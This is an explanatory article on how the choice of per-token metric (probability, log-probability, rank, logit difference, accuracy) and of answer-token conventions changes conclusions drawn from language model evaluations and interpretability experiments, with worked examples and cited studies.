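# How the Choice of Per-Token Metric Changes Conclusions About Language Model Capabilities

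## From a model's raw output to a score

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", it returns a number for every word it could write next, including "Rome", and a separate rule then picks a word to print. Researchers who study whether a model can do something, or how it does it, often use these numbers directly. To report a result, they have to reduce many thousands of numbers to one. They can use the probability of the right answer, the logarithm of that probability, the answer's rank, or its lead over a particular wrong answer, or they can check whether it ranked first.

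A model may fail a prompt by one of these per-token metrics and pass it comfortably by another. Published findings about abilities that appear suddenly, the inner workings of models and the differences between models have depended on which metric the researchers chose.

### Tokens, logits and the softmax

"Word" is a simplification, because models read and write tokens, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are roughly whole words, often with a space attached. Words in other languages break into more tokens. For example, the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers becomes 27 tokens. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce, usually tens of thousands or more.

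One pass of a prompt through the network yields one logit per vocabulary entry, a raw score that can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides each result by the total, which makes them sum to 1:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ and $V$ is the vocabulary. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with four candidates for the next word after "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

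Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, as *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) notes, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Logits therefore have no fixed zero, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the logits' baseline arbitrary. A logit of 2.0 can only be interpreted relative to the other logits.

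### One prompt, five measures

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", because John is giving the drink. "John" is the foil, a plausible wrong answer chosen for comparison with the right one. Suppose a model had a vocabulary of only four tokens and gave them the following logits.

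| Token | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability | Log-probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.548 | −0.601 | 1 |
| Mary | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.333 | −1.101 | 2 |
| a | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.074 | −2.601 | 3 |
| John | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.045 | −3.101 | 4 |

The third column sums to 22.22, which is the denominator of the softmax. The *probability* of the correct token is 7.39 / 22.22, or 0.333.

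*Log-probability* is the natural logarithm of that figure. Taking the logarithm of the softmax splits it into two terms:

$$\log p(t) = z_t - \log \sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}$$

For "Mary" this gives 2.0 − 3.101 = −1.101. A log-probability is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the token is more likely. Log-probabilities are convenient because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add.

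*Rank* is one plus the number of tokens with a higher probability:

$$\text{rank}(t) = 1 + \left|\{v \in V : p(v) > p(t)\}\right|$$

"Mary" has rank 2 if the count starts from one. Some code starts from zero. Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, write the test for a correct top answer as "Rank(Mary)==0", so it helps to check which convention a published rank uses.

*Logit difference* is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of the foil, here 2.0 − 0.0 = 2.0. It equals the difference of the two log-probabilities, and the proof takes one line:

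$$\log p(\text{Mary}) - \log p(\text{John}) = \Big(z_{\text{Mary}} - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}\Big) - \Big(z_{\text{John}} - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}\Big) = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$$

The normalising term is the same for every token, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. In the table, −1.101 minus −3.101 is 2.0, which matches the logit difference. Someone who can get only log-probabilities from a model can therefore still compute the logit difference exactly. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the logit difference as the log-odds between the two names, so raising *e* to it gives the ratio of their probabilities. Here "Mary" is $e^{2}$, or 7.39, times as probable as "John", however much probability the other tokens take.

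*Accuracy* is the share of items on which the model's chosen answer is correct. Over $N$ prompts, with $x_i$ the $i$-th prompt and $c_i$ its correct answer,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_{v \in C} \, p(v \mid x_i) = c_i\Big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the most probable candidate is the correct one and 0 if it isn't. A lot hangs on $C$, the set of candidates. If $C$ is the whole vocabulary, the toy model chooses "the" and scores 0. If $C$ holds only the two names, it chooses "Mary" and scores 1.

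Depending on the metric, the same four logits show that the toy model fails this prompt outright, passes it, or gives the right name more than seven times the probability of the wrong one but only a third of the total probability.

*Greedy decoding* generates text by always taking the most likely next token, so the toy model would write "the". *Large Language Models* points out that greedy text is generic and repetitive, so practitioners mostly sample instead, drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. *Exact match* scores an output 1 if the whole string equals the target and 0 otherwise.

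*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for two measures that suit multiple-choice questions. *Choice-normalised probability* is the probability of the correct option divided by the total probability of the listed options. With the two names as options, the value for "Mary" is 0.333 / (0.333 + 0.045), or 0.88. The *Brier score* is the sum of the squared differences between each option's choice-normalised probability and its target, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. It ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), and the toy model scores about 0.03.

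*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution $Q$ lies from another, $P$, across the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{v \in V} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result. In practice, $Q(v)$ may round to zero. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses a smoothing constant of $10^{-10}$ to prevent division by zero.

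### Narrow behaviours and why one token often suffices

Many studies that use these measures look at narrow behaviours, which a researcher can test with a fixed kind of prompt and a known answer. Examples include choosing the right name, recalling a single fact and adding two digits. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a study of methods for finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, describes about a dozen such tasks. In one, the prompt is "Ashgabat, the capital of" and the correct answer is "Turkmenistan". In another, the prompt is "The author" and the correct answer is "is" rather than "are". Each prompt stops just before the answer, so the researcher tests the model on the next token.

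Single-token answers are attractive mostly because they are convenient to score. One pass through the network gives the probability of every possible answer, without generating text or needing a grader. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, chose the name task partly because the right answer is a single token, "so success is easy to score". Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested letter counting the same way. They ran 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", balanced across the answers 1, 2 and 3, with one pass per prompt. Templates also make it easy to produce foils. Replacing Ashgabat with Thimphu changes the right answer to "Bhutan", which can then serve as a matching wrong answer for the original prompt.

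Scoring a single token position is convenient, but a good score there is evidence only about that position. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which measures how consistent the parts of a model behind a behaviour are from one example to the next, lists the absence of generative and multi-step tasks among its limitations and says that harder tasks may show different trends. Scoring answers that run over several tokens requires further decisions about what to count.

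### Four questions a score may answer

The appropriate measure depends on the question, and there are at least four: what the model will output, how strongly it favours one answer over another, which component contributed to the answer, and how two models differ. It is easy to ask one of these questions and compute a measure suited to another.

Rank, accuracy over the whole vocabulary and exact match are suitable measures of what the model will output. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had GPT-2 small greedily decode three tokens after each of 300 name prompts, and counted a success only if the first alphanumeric token was exactly the right name. A completion beginning with "the" therefore fails, even if the model gives "Mary" a much higher probability than "John". The model succeeded on 239 prompts, or 79.7%. If users will see sampled text, the token's probability is a better guide, since a token with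 probability 0.333 is sampled about one time in three.

Suitable metrics for a model's preference between two answers are the logit difference and accuracy with only those two answers as candidates. Wang and colleagues found that, across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. But the mean probability of the right name was 49%. Presumably most of the remaining probability went to tokens other than the two names, as in the toy example.

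Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their 79.7% as within the range Wang and colleagues reported, but Wang and colleagues' 99.3% is a different quantity, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The metric probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the prompts also differed. Of the 61 failures in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test, 42 came from the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys".

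*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) converts an average logit difference of 3.55 into the statement that the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. This figure is the geometric mean of the ratios across prompts, and the ratio for any single prompt may be far from it.

Finding which component contributed to an output requires looking inside the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total. Apart from a normalisation step, the logit difference is therefore a sum of the components' contributions. Heimersheim and Nanda give this as a reason to prefer the logit difference as a metric. A component that always adds 1 in favour of "Mary" gets a score of 1, whereas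 its effect on the probability depends on what the rest of the model has already contributed.

Comparing against a foil also removes the effect of components that raise both names equally. Suppose a component of the toy model adds 1 to the logits of both names because it detects that some name should come next. The probability of "Mary" rises from 0.333 to 0.548 and its rank goes from 2 to 1, while the logit difference stays at 2.0. Someone studying how the model distinguishes Mary from John would want to ignore that component, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the logit difference for this reason. The probability or log-probability is better for studying why the model predicts a name at all, because both include the component's effect.

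The usual experiment for this purpose is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another run and measures how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, run the model on a clean prompt, then on a corrupted one with a different answer, then on the corrupted one again with a single component's activation restored from the clean run. They express the effect as the share of the logit difference that the patch recovers:

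$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch recovered nothing, and 1 means it recovered everything. Researchers can use KL divergence instead of the logit difference, which requires no foil. But according to *Beyond Patching*, KL divergence treats every shift of probability as a departure from the original, whether it helps or hurts the correct answer.

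That indifference is less of a drawback when comparing two models or two runs of one model. For example, the toy models before and after the extra component is added have a KL divergence of 0.12 and different greedy outputs, but the same logit difference.

In *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran identical models on NVIDIA and AMD chips, whose arithmetic rounds differently. For Jais, an 8-billion-parameter model, only 9% of the logits matched bit for bit, yet 93.5% of the generated responses were identical. Switching the AMD chip to higher-precision arithmetic cut the squared error of the logits by 43% and the KL divergence by 37%, but it barely changed which token ranked first and did not significantly change benchmark accuracy.

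On OLMoE, a model of a different design, the same switch to higher precision raised the logit error by 10.7% but lowered the KL divergence by 3.8%. The two metrics can move in opposite directions because a shift shared by all the logits increases the logit error but doesn't affect the KL divergence. Higher precision therefore made the chips agree less by logit error but more by KL divergence.

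## Deciding which tokens count as the answer

The measures in the previous section were all applied to questions whose correct answer was one known token, such as "Mary". Most questions don't have an answer like that. Before choosing between probability and rank, evaluators have to decide which spellings are right, which wrong answers to compare them with, and whether to take the answer from the probabilities or from text the model writes. These decisions alone can change a score by more than ten points.

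### Spellings that count

Most vocabularies have two tokens for the same word, one with a leading space and one without. In the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines which of the two should count as the answer when a multiple-choice prompt ends in "Answer:". Using the token with the space raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.5 points for all 15 models tested on MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored higher than Qwen 2.5 72B without the space (82.3% to 81.9%) but lower with it (82.6% to 83.2%). On HellaSwag, another multiple-choice benchmark, the choice of token changed the Qwen model's accuracy by more than 11 points.

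*Mind the Gap* recommends the token with the space. A good reason to use it is that a tokeniser given the finished text "Answer: D" produces that token, so this is presumably the form that appeared in the model's training data. Higher accuracy alone isn't a good reason to prefer a measurement. Numbered options need a separate check, because some tokenisers split " 10" and " 30" into a space followed by digits. The first token is then the same for every option, and Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoring the Wrong Question* that a shared first token cannot distinguish the options.

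If several spellings of an answer are acceptable, their probabilities add, because the model can write only one token next. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 0.30, "yes" 0.15, "No" 0.35 and "no" 0.02. "No" wins if only the capitalised forms count, but "yes" wins by 0.45 to 0.37 if both forms count. The same kinds of spelling should count for every option, because an option with more accepted spellings has an unfair advantage.

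Synonyms raise the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody can list every way of phrasing an answer. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) replaced each correct option in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with its highest-likelihood paraphrase. This raised the accuracy of their 1-billion-parameter models by about 8 points. Replacing only the wrong options this way lowered it by about 12 points.

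Janeiro and colleagues interpret the gain as knowledge that the benchmark's wording had hidden. Some of it must be an artefact, though, because an option with six chances to score well has an advantage over options with one chance each, whatever the model knows. Their proposed method, ParaEval, is fairer because it gives every option up to six phrasings and scores each option by its best one. Under ParaEval, the English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 72.3% to 70.5%. Janeiro and colleagues suggest that the model had been benefiting from wrong options that were easy to dismiss because they were awkwardly phrased.

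### Foils

A logit difference can change sign when the foil changes. In the earlier toy example, the logit for "Mary" is 2.0 higher than for "John" and 1.5 higher than for "a", but 0.5 lower than for "the". Only the comparison with "John" measures the choice between the two people in the sentence.

Results on multiple-choice questions also depend on the wrong options. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) varied how the wrong options were picked while keeping the prompt format, scoring code and models fixed. For one model, the correlation used to measure popularity bias was −0.89 under one way of picking them and +0.19 under another. A measured popularity bias therefore partly reflects how the wrong options were picked.

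Wrong options can also reveal the answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed models only the options from 400 legal questions that had already passed a screening step. Guessing would score 25%. Amazon's Nova Pro scored 25.5%, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 52.4%. For GPT-5.6, a score of 52% on the full questions would therefore be no evidence of legal knowledge. Testing a model on the options alone takes little compute, but the test must be repeated for each new model.

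### Answers of several tokens

When an answer runs over several tokens, the model gives a probability for each token given the ones before it. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ made of tokens $a_1$ to $a_n$, the log-probability of the whole string is the sum:

$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(a_j \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

Each extra token adds a log-probability that is zero or negative to the answer's total, so long answers tend to score worse than short ones. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that maintains the widely used benchmarking program Evaluation Harness, describes four ways to handle this. The sum can be left as it is, divided by the number of tokens, divided by the number of bytes, or reduced by subtracting the log-probability the model assigns to the same answer without the question.

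The four can give different results. Suppose the question is "Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?" and the options are "oxygen", "carbon dioxide" and "sulphur hexafluoride". The numbers below are invented, and the byte counts include the space before each word.

| Option | Tokens | Bytes | Sum | Per token | Per byte | Sum without the question | Gain from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
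| oxygen | 1 | 7 | **−2.0** | −2.00 | −0.286 | −8.0 | 6.0 |
| carbon dioxide | 2 | 15 | −2.4 | −1.20 | **−0.160** | −9.5 | **7.1** |
| sulphur hexafluoride | 6 | 21 | −5.7 | **−0.95** | −0.271 | −12.0 | 6.3 |

Scoring by *summed log-probability* selects "oxygen", the wrong answer. The sum is the log of the probability that text sampled from the model begins with the answer string. This probability is 13.5% for "oxygen" and 9.1% for "carbon dioxide".

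The *per-token average* is highest for "sulphur hexafluoride", which the model would write about once in 300 tries. Its six tokens are "sul", "ph", "ur", "hex", "aflu" and "oride", with log-probabilities of −4.2, −0.1, −0.1, −1.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The model is very unlikely to begin the phrase, but after the first token most of the others are nearly certain, which raises the average. The average also depends on the tokeniser. If "hexafluoride" were a single token and the string had the same total probability, the average would be −5.7 / 4, or −1.43, and "carbon dioxide" would score higher. EleutherAI leaves the per-token score out of its Harness for this reason, although OpenAI used it for most of the tasks in its tests of GPT-3.

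The *per-byte average* divides the sum by the text's length in bytes. It picks "carbon dioxide", and splitting the same string into different tokens would not change it. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, while accented letters and characters in other scripts take two or more, so this is only roughly an average per character. The Harness reports accuracy from the plain sum as "acc" and from the per-byte average as "acc_norm". Readers need to know which of the two a paper reports.

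*Bits per byte* is the same quantity with the sign reversed and the logarithm in base 2:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{bytes}} = -\frac{\ln P(\text{text})}{\text{bytes} \times \ln 2}$$

For "carbon dioxide" this metric is 2.4 / (15 × 0.693), or 0.23. It is 0.39 for "sulphur hexafluoride" and 0.41 for "oxygen". Lower values are better. Researchers use the metric to compare models that divide text into tokens differently, and they mostly compute it over long passages rather than single answers.

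The *correction for the string's own likelihood* measures how much the question raises an option's probability. "Oxygen" is a common word, with a log-probability of −8.0 without the question, and the question makes it about 400 times as likely ($e^{6.0}$). The question makes "carbon dioxide" about 1,200 times as likely ($e^{7.1}$), so the correction selects "carbon dioxide". This correction helps when some options are more common than others, but it requires a second pass through the model and a decision about what "without the question" means. It can also favour a string the model would almost never write. OpenAI used it for GPT-3 on only three benchmarks, and EleutherAI notes that the only reason given was that it improved performance. Choosing the rule after seeing the scores makes them hard to interpret.

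Janeiro and colleagues compared these rules by training one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so that both should have learned the same facts. They then tested each model on ARC-Easy in the language it was trained on.

| Scoring rule | English model | Spanish model | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | 71.6 | 66.3 | +5.3 |
| Average per character | 66.6 | 60.7 | +5.9 |
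| Average per token | 65.7 | 57.7 | +8.0 |
| Corrected for likelihood without the question | 61.2 | 56.9 | +4.4 |
| Written answer, exact match | 33.1 | 33.2 | −0.1 |

The English model's accuracy falls by ten points from the first row to the fourth, and the gap between the models nearly doubles from the fourth row to the third. No normalisation removed the gap, but having the models write their answers did. Written answers don't always remove it, though. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions scored by exact match, the English model's lead fell only from 6.1 points to 4.4 after Janeiro and colleagues improved the prompts and accepted more phrasings. An exact-match score depends on which strings someone chose to accept as much as a likelihood score does.

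### Letters or full answers

Another way to avoid the length problem is to label the options and score only the labels. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between text scoring and label scoring with the question "Which animal is a mammal?" In text scoring, the evaluator compares the likelihood of "bottlenose dolphin" with that of "great white shark" and the other options. In label scoring, the prompt lists the same animals as (A) to (D), and the evaluator compares the likelihood of "(B)" with that of the other three labels. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a competition on knowledge of Arabic and Islamic culture, used label scoring specifically to keep answer length from biasing the results. The drawback is that the model also has to connect each label with its option, which is a separate skill.

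The best-known dispute over these choices came in 2023. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, and users noticed that the MMLU scores of Meta's LLaMA models were much lower there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the discrepancy to three programs that all claimed to compute "MMLU":

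- The original code, from the benchmark's creators at Berkeley, compared the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and ignored every other token.
- Stanford's HELM required the model to produce the right letter, so that letter had to beat the whole vocabulary.
- The January 2023 version of EleutherAI's Harness compared the likelihoods of the full answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

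| Model | Original | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

Under the Harness, LLaMA-65B lost 15 points, and Falcon-40B ranked first of these five models, up from third under the other two programs. By contrast, the weakest models, GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B, were close to the guessing rate of 0.25 when scored on letters but clearly above it when scored on full answers. A plausible reason is that these models had learned something about the answers but could not reliably match an answer to its letter.

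The original code and HELM give nearly the same scores, although only HELM marks an answer wrong when a token other than the four letters comes first. Such cases were probably rare, because each prompt began with five worked examples that ended in a letter. The three programs also worded their prompts slightly differently, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole discrepancy.

The Harness's maintainers changed its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard after evaluating more than 11,000 models. Confusion continued after the fix, and Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for still reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts. It published every raw prompt and prediction behind its own figures.

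More recent evidence suggests that the choice between letters and text matters less for ranking models than it did in 2023. Luo and colleagues scored 18 open models both ways on 2,399 items from four benchmarks. Among 17 of them, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. But the models ranged from under 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, so almost any reasonable test would put them in about the same order. The rankings also came from a statistical model fitted to the answers rather than from raw accuracy. The scoring rule still affected which questions a given model got right. Success depended more on which option was correct when the evaluator scored letters than when it scored text.

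### When the first token is not the answer

A letter's probability at the first position is informative only if the model is about to write a letter. For early models this was a reasonable assumption, or at least there was no alternative. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that a base model, which has learned only to continue text, follows instructions so poorly that its written answer may be impossible to interpret. Chat-tuned models, which developers train further to follow instructions and hold conversations, can answer in words, and may begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer.

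In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's first-token answer disagrees with its written answer. They tested six chat-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU questions and 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys, presenting each question ten times with the options in a different order each time. They took the option letter with the highest log-probability as the first-token answer. To identify the option chosen in the written answer, they trained a classifier, which was 99% accurate.

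On the opinion questions, the two answers differed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. The results on MMLU, with an instruction to "only give a single letter", were as follows.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6 | 53.9 |
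| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3 | 65.9 |

Two scoring methods can produce similar accuracies but different answers to many questions. Llama 2 70B's accuracy was only 1.7 points lower under first-token scoring, but its answers under the two methods differed on more than an eighth of the questions.

Some of the disagreement comes from refusals. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero on that subject, while first-token scoring still credited it with answers. Either score could be right, depending on whether the test is meant to measure what the model knows or what it will tell a user. In other cases, the first-token result is misleading. When the prompt included a sample answer reading "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's most likely letter on the opinion questions was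 C about 85% of the time, but its written answers were spread much more evenly, so the first-token result mostly reflected the example.

Wang, Hu and colleagues found an even larger gap in Google's Gemma 7B, which scored 30.2% on MMLU when graded by its first token and 50.8% when graded by its written answer. Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so the answer letter was the third token. Grading by the third token instead made the results slightly more stable, but still less stable than grading by the written answer.

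These models are now old, and newer ones follow formatting instructions better, but the first token can still be a poor guide to the answer. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied the opening token of solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its top opening token an average probability of 0.995. They then forced the model to begin with its 20th most likely token, which had a probability of about three in ten million, and let it continue normally. It solved 96.63% of the problems, compared with 96.66% when they forced the top token. The first token's probability reflected how the model was likely to start a solution and carried almost no information about whether the answer would be right.

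That doesn't hold for every model. The same switch lowered the share solved from 70.0% to 55.3% for the base version of Gemma 4 31B, and from 96.4% to 90.1% for the tuned Qwen3.6-27B. The opener can affect the answer, but its probability doesn't measure the answer's quality.

Guo and colleagues found a failure that is harder to notice. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. They scored the five numbers at the first token. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost exactly 1, because it answered the quoted question first, and the five numbers shared a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². Choice-normalised probability divides by that total, so the five values still added up to 1 and looked like a normal forecast.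 Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts were no better than chance at separating the questions the reader got right from those the reader got wrong (an AUC of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

They propose adding up the raw probabilities of the options' first tokens before normalising. If the total is below one half, the model is probably about to write something else. One remedy is to write the beginning of the model's reply for it. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.62, which is still a weak forecast. A low total is a warning, but it does not prove that the measurement has failed. In another test, on trivia questions, the relative probabilities of "True" and "False" were a good guide to whether the model's own answer was correct, although the two tokens together had almost no probability.

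A high total doesn't prove success either. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is a valid option letter but the wrong one. Prefilling the reply can prevent this too, because the letter A is much less likely to be an article after a phrase such as "The correct answer is".

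### Comparing likelihoods or asking the model

Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, tested whether a model's likelihoods and its written answers can be used interchangeably. Their questions covered irony, metaphor, humour and other non-literal language. They derived answers from four models in five ways: free writing, the likelihood of the option's text, the likelihood of its label, ratings on a five-point scale, and the similarity between the model's internal representations of the question and of each option.

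The answers changed with the method, both within one model and in comparisons between models. Label scoring was the most accurate method for three of the four models, and free writing was slightly better for the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. For one of the other models, text-davinci-002, the best method was writing, text likelihood or label likelihood, depending on the kind of question. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that someone free to choose among methods afterwards can unintentionally overstate a result, and they suggest registering the method in advance. Their warning still applies, but it isn't safe to assume that the methods would rank the same way for current models, because the test used one small dataset and models that are several generations old.

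The argument for using likelihoods is that they reveal graded knowledge the model may be unable to report. In *Log probability scores provide a closer match to human plausibility judgments*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues gave models pairs of contexts such as "Aalok likes Ben" and "Aalok hates Ben", followed by "Aalok and Ben are friends". In one condition they asked which context made more sense, and in another they asked for ratings from 1 to 5. In the third they checked, without asking a question, whether the final sentence had a higher log-probability after the sensible context. The scored sentence is the same after both contexts, so its length and the frequency of its words cancel out, and the comparison needs none of the corrections described above.

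The likelihood comparison was right 72% to 83% of the time across five models. Direct choices were right 49% to 53% of the time, where chance is 50%, and ratings did little better except for one model, which reached 64%. The base model MPT-7B picked the first context in 346 of 350 choices, yet comparing its likelihoods identified the right context 79% of the time, so the model had knowledge that the question format failed to bring out. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts would probably help a lot, and the models were older and smaller than those people use now.

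Likelihoods also take little compute. According to *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), scoring a single known answer takes one pass through the network and a multiple-choice question takes one per option, but generating an answer takes one per token. The difference matters when testing hundreds of checkpoints during training. Access to likelihoods is more of an obstacle. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, notes that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. These consistently included the option letters, but such a list is generally not enough to score an arbitrary sentence.

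The argument for scoring written answers is simpler because they are what users see. A model that ranks the right option above three wrong ones may still be unable to produce it without seeing the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that multiple choice tests whether a model can distinguish between answers, not whether it can generate them. It recommends letting the model write freely and having a second model check its answer against a reference. Even fairly small checking models agreed with human graders almost as often as the humans agreed with one another.

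Scoring written answers also lets the model reason before answering, which first-token scoring does not. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.5% or 63.9% on MMLU when it had to answer immediately, depending on how the space before the answer letter was handled. When it reasoned first, it scored 69.6% or 70.1%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Both practices are currently in use. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (August 2026) calls first-token scoring of the letters the standard protocol, and also scores the full text of the options to check its main finding. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (November 2026) tells the model to reply with only a letter and extracts that letter with a pattern-matching program. If the program can't find one, a second model reads the reply and identifies the chosen option.

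## Choosing among probability, log-probability, rank, logit difference and accuracy

Even when the answer and foil tokens are fixed, the five measures can give different results, because a large change in a model's logits can barely affect some of them while a small change can sharply affect others.

### What happens when the correct logit rises

Let $z$ be the logit of the correct token, and hold every other logit fixed. If $S$ is the sum of *e* to the power of each of the other logits, the softmax gives

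$$p = \frac{e^{z}}{e^{z} + S}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{e^{z} S}{(e^{z} + S)^2} = p(1-p)$$

This slope is steepest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.25, and falls towards zero at both ends. Dividing it by $p$ gives the slope of the log-probability:

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1 - p$$

As the correct token's logit $z$ rises, its log-probability increases at a rate close to 1 if the token is unlikely and close to 0 if it is nearly certain. The logit difference changes one for one with $z$, whatever its starting value. Rank and accuracy change in jumps, and only when the correct token overtakes another.

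The table shows the effect of adding 2 to the correct logit from three starting points.

| Starting probability | New probability | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference | Ranked first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | +0.006 | +1.99 | +2 | Almost certainly not, before or after |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | +0.46 | +0.93 | +2 | Perhaps before, certainly after |
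| 0.99 | 0.9986 | +0.009 | +0.009 | +2 | Before and after |

Heimersheim and Nanda also note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline probability. A ranking of a model's parts by their effect on probability therefore partly reflects that baseline.

The last row shows *saturation*. Once the correct token has a probability of 0.99, its log-probability can rise by only about 0.01, however much its logit grows. Log-probability is therefore a poor measure on prompts the model has already mastered, although it is sensitive on hard ones.

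Rank and accuracy have a corresponding problem, *threshold effects*. Suppose the right answer trails the top token by 4.5 logits and ten components each add 1 to its logit. If a researcher switches them on one at a time, accuracy stays at 0 for the first four, jumps to 1 at the fifth and doesn't change again. All ten contribute equally, but only the one switched on fifth appears to matter, so the conclusion depends on the order.

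Both problems appear in a patching experiment that Heimersheim and Nanda plot for GPT-2 medium on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank jumps around layer 15 and is flat elsewhere. The probability jumps around layer 17, but the logit difference rises only modestly there, and the log-probability levels off afterward. A researcher using rank would therefore look for the cause in a different layer than one using probability.

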